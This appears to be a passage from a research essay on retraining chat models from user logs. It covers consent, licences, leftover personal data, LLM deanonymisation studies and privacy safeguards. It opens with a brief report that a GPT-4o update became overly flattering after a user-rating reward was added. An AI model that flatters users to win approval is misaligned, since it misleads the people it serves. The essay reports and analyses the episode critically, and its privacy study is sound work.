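Companies that retrain on usage have data that outsiders lack, but they publish few details. OpenAI gave an unusually frank account after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, a few days after release, because the model had become too flattering. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. In tests before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was off.

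Giving people the retrained model therefore doesn't guarantee that a problem will be caught. A short trial measures first impressions, and people may like flattery at first. The episode also involved only one update, and OpenAI's account doesn't show whether people began to ask the flattering model for different things.

Cursor's loop, which can release a retrained coding model every five hours, is much closer to the process a self-training experiment imitates. Because the rounds are so short, the model learns from people's reactions to a version almost identical to itself. Cursor can also see how behaviour changes from one release to the next, but outsiders can't tell from its account how much its users adapt to the model.

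### A dataset that would fill the gap

Chen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to what is needed. They released their data and models, and recorded how likely the model had been to choose each action, which is exactly what WildChat lacks for importance weighting. But the data covers one game with shapes. A dataset for open conversation would need the following:

- At least five generations of one model, with the weights of each and a list of the conversations that trained it.
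- Every reply, accepted or rejected, with the filter's score and the probability of each token.
- A lasting pseudonym for each user, so that researchers can see when people arrive, change their habits and leave.
- Random assignment of users to models. Some people would move to each new generation, and others would stay with generation 0.
- Outcome labels for a sample of requests, collected later. A week after the landlord email, for instance, the service could ask whether the heater works.

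The experiment would also need a second line of models, trained the way an outside researcher would have to train them. Each generation would answer only first-round requests, with a simulated user as the filter. New users would then get the final model from one of the two lines at random. If people did equally well with both, frozen prompts and simulated users would have been good enough for that service. Any difference would show how much those substitutes had missed.

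The final test doesn't need to be very large. A standard rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the expected success rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a success rate of 60% and a difference of 3 percentage points, this gives about 4,300 people per group. Chen and colleagues paid about $1.55 per game, so 8,600 short conversations at that price would cost around $13,000. Running the service for five generations would cost far more, mainly because people need a reason to come back.

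An easier first step would be to add the second line of models to a game like Chen and colleagues'. Because the game's outcomes are known, the researchers could also count the wrong selections the simulated user let through and compare that number with the errors made when the filter relied on real players' messages.

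## Did the people in the logs agree to this use?

Visitors to both websites had to agree to the release of their chats before they could use a chatbot. But they didn't approve any particular experiment, and a self-training loop can use their words in ways that few of them likely expected.

### What did people accept?

WildChat's visitors saw a two-step agreement that covered the collection and publication of their conversations. It listed research, service improvement and product development among the purposes. The Allen Institute for AI describes the arrangement as free access to the chatbots in exchange for "consensual chat history collection". LMSYS asked for permission in the website's terms of use, and Zheng and colleagues treat acceptance of those terms as consent to the release.

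WildChat's procedure seems better, because a separate agreement about data is easier to notice than a clause in general terms of use. Neither procedure shows that people understood what would happen. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust No Bot* that no one can tell from the logs whether users thought they were talking to a chat tool, a model, a company or a group of researchers.

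Large providers generally ask for less explicit permission than WildChat did, since many appear to train on chats by default. WildChat's users agreed more clearly than a provider's users who have never opened the settings page. But they also gave up more privacy, because anyone can download WildChat, while a company that trains on chats normally keeps them private. A company's users can also opt out later, which keeps their new chats out of training.

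### What do the licences allow?

A dataset's licence is an agreement between its publisher and the researcher who downloads it, and the people who wrote the chats have no part in it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) first released WildChat under its ImpACT licences, which come in three versions for data of low, medium and high risk. WildChat's paper doesn't state which version applied. The current licence is ODC-By, which Hicke and Tomlinson give for WildChat-4.8M. The table combines licence summaries by Ai2 and Open Data Commons, the project behind ODC-By.

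| Licence | May a researcher share the dataset? | May a researcher share models or datasets made from it? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpACT, low risk | Yes | Yes | No banned uses |
| ImpACT, medium risk | No | Yes | No banned uses |
| ImpACT, high risk | No | No | No banned uses |
| ODC-By | Yes | Yes | Credit the source |

Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) bans, among other uses, military surveillance, predicting that an individual will commit a crime, and publishing machine-written text without disclosing its origin. Anyone who passes on the data or something derived from it must hold the next user to the same limits. Ai2's summary counts a trained model as derived from the data, but this is debatable because the legal text defines derivatives by reference to American copyright law.

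ODC-By has no list of banned uses. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that the institute made the same change for Dolma, a large collection of training text, because researchers had used it in unexpected ways and needed a more flexible licence. That is a good reason to relax the licence on general training text but a weaker one for private chats, because users can't have considered uses that surprised even the publisher.

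WildChat is released under Open Data Commons' *ODC Attribution License (ODC-By)*, which covers rights over the database as a whole but not over its individual contents. According to the licence's preamble, privacy and data protection rights may also apply. A researcher can therefore comply with the licence and still lack permission from the people in the logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M has its own agreement, which may not allow everything that ODC-By does.

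A person who regrets a chat has little chance of withdrawing it. Neither website had accounts, which helps protect users' anonymity but would also make it hard for them to prove they wrote a conversation. They could find an old chat by searching for its text and ask Ai2 to delete it, but other copies would remain. UMass Unity's *Wildchat* page, for instance, lists a copy on a university computing cluster that was downloaded in July 2024 from a third party's upload. Feuer and Hegde's collection repeats the prompts in dozens of further datasets, each with another model's replies. Even the low-risk ImpACT licence required researchers to delete the data only if Ai2 ended their licence for a breach, not if a user asked.

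### What personal data is left?

Before releasing WildChat, its makers used Presidio, a rule-based program, to remove personal details. Mireshghallah and colleagues then checked 5,000 of the English conversations, each from a different hashed IP address, with a commercial detector from Microsoft. The detector still found personal details in over 70% of the queries.

That figure overstates the danger, because most of the details were names of people and organisations, and many of the people may be characters in stories. The detector also mistook pieces of program code for web addresses. The rarer finds are more worrying. Email addresses and physical addresses were nearly always correctly labelled, and many belonged to real people. Most of the supposed bank account numbers were access tokens, which work like passwords for services such as Telegram, and none was a real account number. One supposed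 passport number was real.

Personal details often appeared in requests where users might not realize they were disclosing anything. The detector found them in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, probably because people paste in whole documents without removing these details first.

Almost 15% of the queries also touched on a sensitive subject that such detectors don't look for, like sexual preferences or drug use. GPT-4 assigned these labels, and about 87% were right in a hand-checked sample. Deleting every name would leave this material in place, though it does little harm as long as nobody can tell who wrote it.

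### Can someone put a name to a conversation?

Recent experiments suggest that deleting names protects people much less than it did in 2023. Several used 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, which Anthropic had published without names. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), a language model with web search identified 6 of 24 participants who had mentioned specific research projects, by matching their descriptions to publications. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) identified 9 of 33 scientists. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched for all 1,250 participants and found 43 matches that passed its checks, or 3.4%. The first two rates are higher because scientists who describe published work are unusually easy to find.

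Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so Wen and Li couldn't tell how many people they had missed. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The five best systems named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Wen and Li then took a sample of the interviews in which at least one system had named the right person, and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. The people behind these interviews had publicised themselves on Reddit and linked to their own websites, so a typical WildChat user should be much harder to identify.

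In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) treated the newest quarter of the conversations in WildChat-4.8M as anonymous and tried to match them to users' earlier ones by comparing numerical summaries of the text. At best, they correctly matched at least one conversation for about 10% of the users with earlier conversations. At the same setting, they wrongly matched up to 10% of the users who had none.

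Suppose 1,000 people write anonymously, and half of them have a known history. The method would correctly match about 50 of those 500 and wrongly match about 50 of the other 500, so a match is at most a lead. A match also connects a chat only to other chats, not to a name, though any of those chats might contain one. Still, deleting the hashed addresses wouldn't completely separate one person's conversations. Programs that rewrite prompts to hide a person's style made almost no difference. In SWE-chat, the log of coding agents, Pham and colleagues matched 50% to 75% of roughly 30 developers.

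### Which uses go beyond what people would expect?

The simplest kind of loop stays close to the original request. For example, someone asked a chatbot to write an email to a landlord, and another model writes that email again in a lab. Three other uses are harder to defend.

For their training method, Jin and colleagues built personas from each person's linked conversations. The personas mostly describe harmless tastes, such as a wish for short answers, though they also noticed users who kept returning to role-play with the same characters. Linking the conversations is a larger concern than what the personas describe, because chats about a broken heater, an illness and a job application may each be anonymous but together could identify the person who wrote them. Jin and colleagues mention privacy-preserving personalisation as future work.

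Another use is training a model to imitate what users typed. Ai2 did this itself with WildLlama, a model trained on WildChat that predicts users' prompts as well as the chatbot's replies. The collectors evidently considered this acceptable, but that doesn't show that visitors expected it. A simulator trained on hundreds of thousands of conversations resembles nobody in particular, which makes it easier to accept than one trained on a single person's history, which would be much closer to impersonation.

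The third is releasing models or synthetic data. If the request for the landlord email contains a name and an address, a good answer will repeat both. Once the filter accepts that answer, the model learns to write those details. Publishing the accepted answers also reveals the name and address, even if the researcher deletes the users' prompts.

Broad consent arguably covers all three. WildChat's agreement mentioned product development, which goes well beyond academic study, and people who agree to publication should expect strangers to reuse their text. Training a language model is also an obvious use for chats that an AI institute collects. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which studies WildChat's users, justifies its research by citing their explicit consent and the urgent need to understand how people use these tools, though it concedes that some risk may remain. A similar public interest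 applies to self-training loops, because outsiders have few other ways to study what companies do with chats.

The case against saying they agreed is that people can't weigh a use that nobody described to them. The offer of free GPT-4 gave them a reason to click through the agreement quickly, and they have no practical way to withdraw from it now. Those who joined in 2023 also accepted a smaller risk than they now face, since they could hardly have foreseen cheap agents that search the web to identify who wrote an anonymous text.

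Broad consent seems sufficient for a loop that uses separate conversations and publishes only its results. It is a much weaker justification for personas and public releases. The public interest doesn't make up for that weakness, because a study can usually report what happened to the model without releasing it.

### People who agreed to nothing

Users also write about other people, such as a landlord, who never accepted any terms. Mireshghallah and colleagues' examples from WildChat include a teacher's reference for a student, with the student's marks, and a work email that names a business contact. Another user asked about a girlfriend's video with another boy. The people described in these chats could not have refused, and they are unlikely ever to learn that they are in the data. Even if the user's consent is read broadly, it can't replace theirs.

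Software can't reliably tell real people in the logs from invented characters, especially in erotic stories, where a user may have borrowed the name of someone they know. The safest treatment is to replace every personal name, whether it looks real or fictional. Ordinary requests need an exception for public figures and famous characters, because a question about Napoleon makes no sense with another name in it.

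### Does consent make the sample less typical?

People who let a website publish their chats probably differ from those who would refuse, and this affects what a self-training experiment on public logs can show. Suppose 30% of the requests to a company's chatbot concern private matters, and users agree to publish 10% of these and 40% of the rest. Private requests then make up only about 10% of the public log. Suppose also that the loop's filter accepts the same share of answers to both kinds of request, but 40% of the accepted answers to private requests are failures, compared with 10% of the others. Failures then make up 19% of the company's training data but only 13% of the data an experimenter gets from the public log. These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic because users may be less able to judge health advice than an email.

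Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some people used WildChat to hide their activity from OpenAI, which would have biased the logs toward erotic stories and jailbreaks.

The form of consent may also affect what the logs contain. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared WildChat with ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had individually chosen to share. ShareGPT had much higher rates of explanations, information requests and code, whereas story writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat. People may be more selective when they share one conversation at a time than when they agree in advance to share everything. The two services also attracted different users, so consent may explain only part of the difference.

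### Practical safeguards

An experimenter should scan the logs again before the first round, preferably with a local model so that the text doesn't go to another company. Deleting every flagged conversation would remove most of the dataset, so it makes sense to delete only the access tokens, email addresses and home addresses, and to replace real names with invented ones that stay the same throughout a conversation. The accepted answers also need a scan in every round, since they can repeat details that the first scan missed.

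Masking names won't protect someone whose story is unique. Wen and Li suggest having an agent try to identify the person, using its searches to find the phrases that reveal who they are, and removing those phrases. This could help with a small set of conversations that a researcher wants to publish, but running such an agent on a million real people's chats would itself be a serious intrusion.

The experimenter can delete the hashed addresses after using them to separate training users from test users. Keeping only one or a few conversations from each address also limits how much the model learns about any one person. This should not hurt performance much, because Jin and colleagues got better results from many users than from a few with long histories.

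Researchers who need personas can invent them. In Jin and colleagues' sample of 5,000 users, 36.0% preferred concise answers and 49.9% preferred expansive ones, while 24.1% wanted explanations for beginners and 59.8% wanted expert detail. Drawing each trait separately at random in these proportions produces varied simulated users, none of whom is a real person. This method loses any connection between the traits, such as a tendency for experts to want short answers.

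To respect later deletions, the experimenter can store each conversation's identifier and check before every round whether the publisher has removed the conversation. Restarting from generation 0 keeps the next generation from training directly on a deleted conversation, though the conversation may still influence it through answers that earlier generations wrote.

Before releasing any model, the experimenter should test whether it has memorised its training data. One way is to plant invented secrets. A few training requests could ask for a letter to a visitor that includes a made-up six-digit door code, with some codes appearing once and others ten times. After each round, the experimenter gives the model the beginning of each letter to continue. A random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so if the model reproduces a code it saw only once, real addresses and tokens are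 probably at risk too.

A user simulator trains directly on real messages, so it needs a second test. The experimenter gives it the first half of real messages from training users and from test users, and counts how often it completes them word for word. Stock phrases will produce some exact matches in both groups. If it completes 2% of the training messages exactly but only 0.1% of the test messages, it has memorized most of the training messages it matched, and the experimenter shouldn't release the weights.
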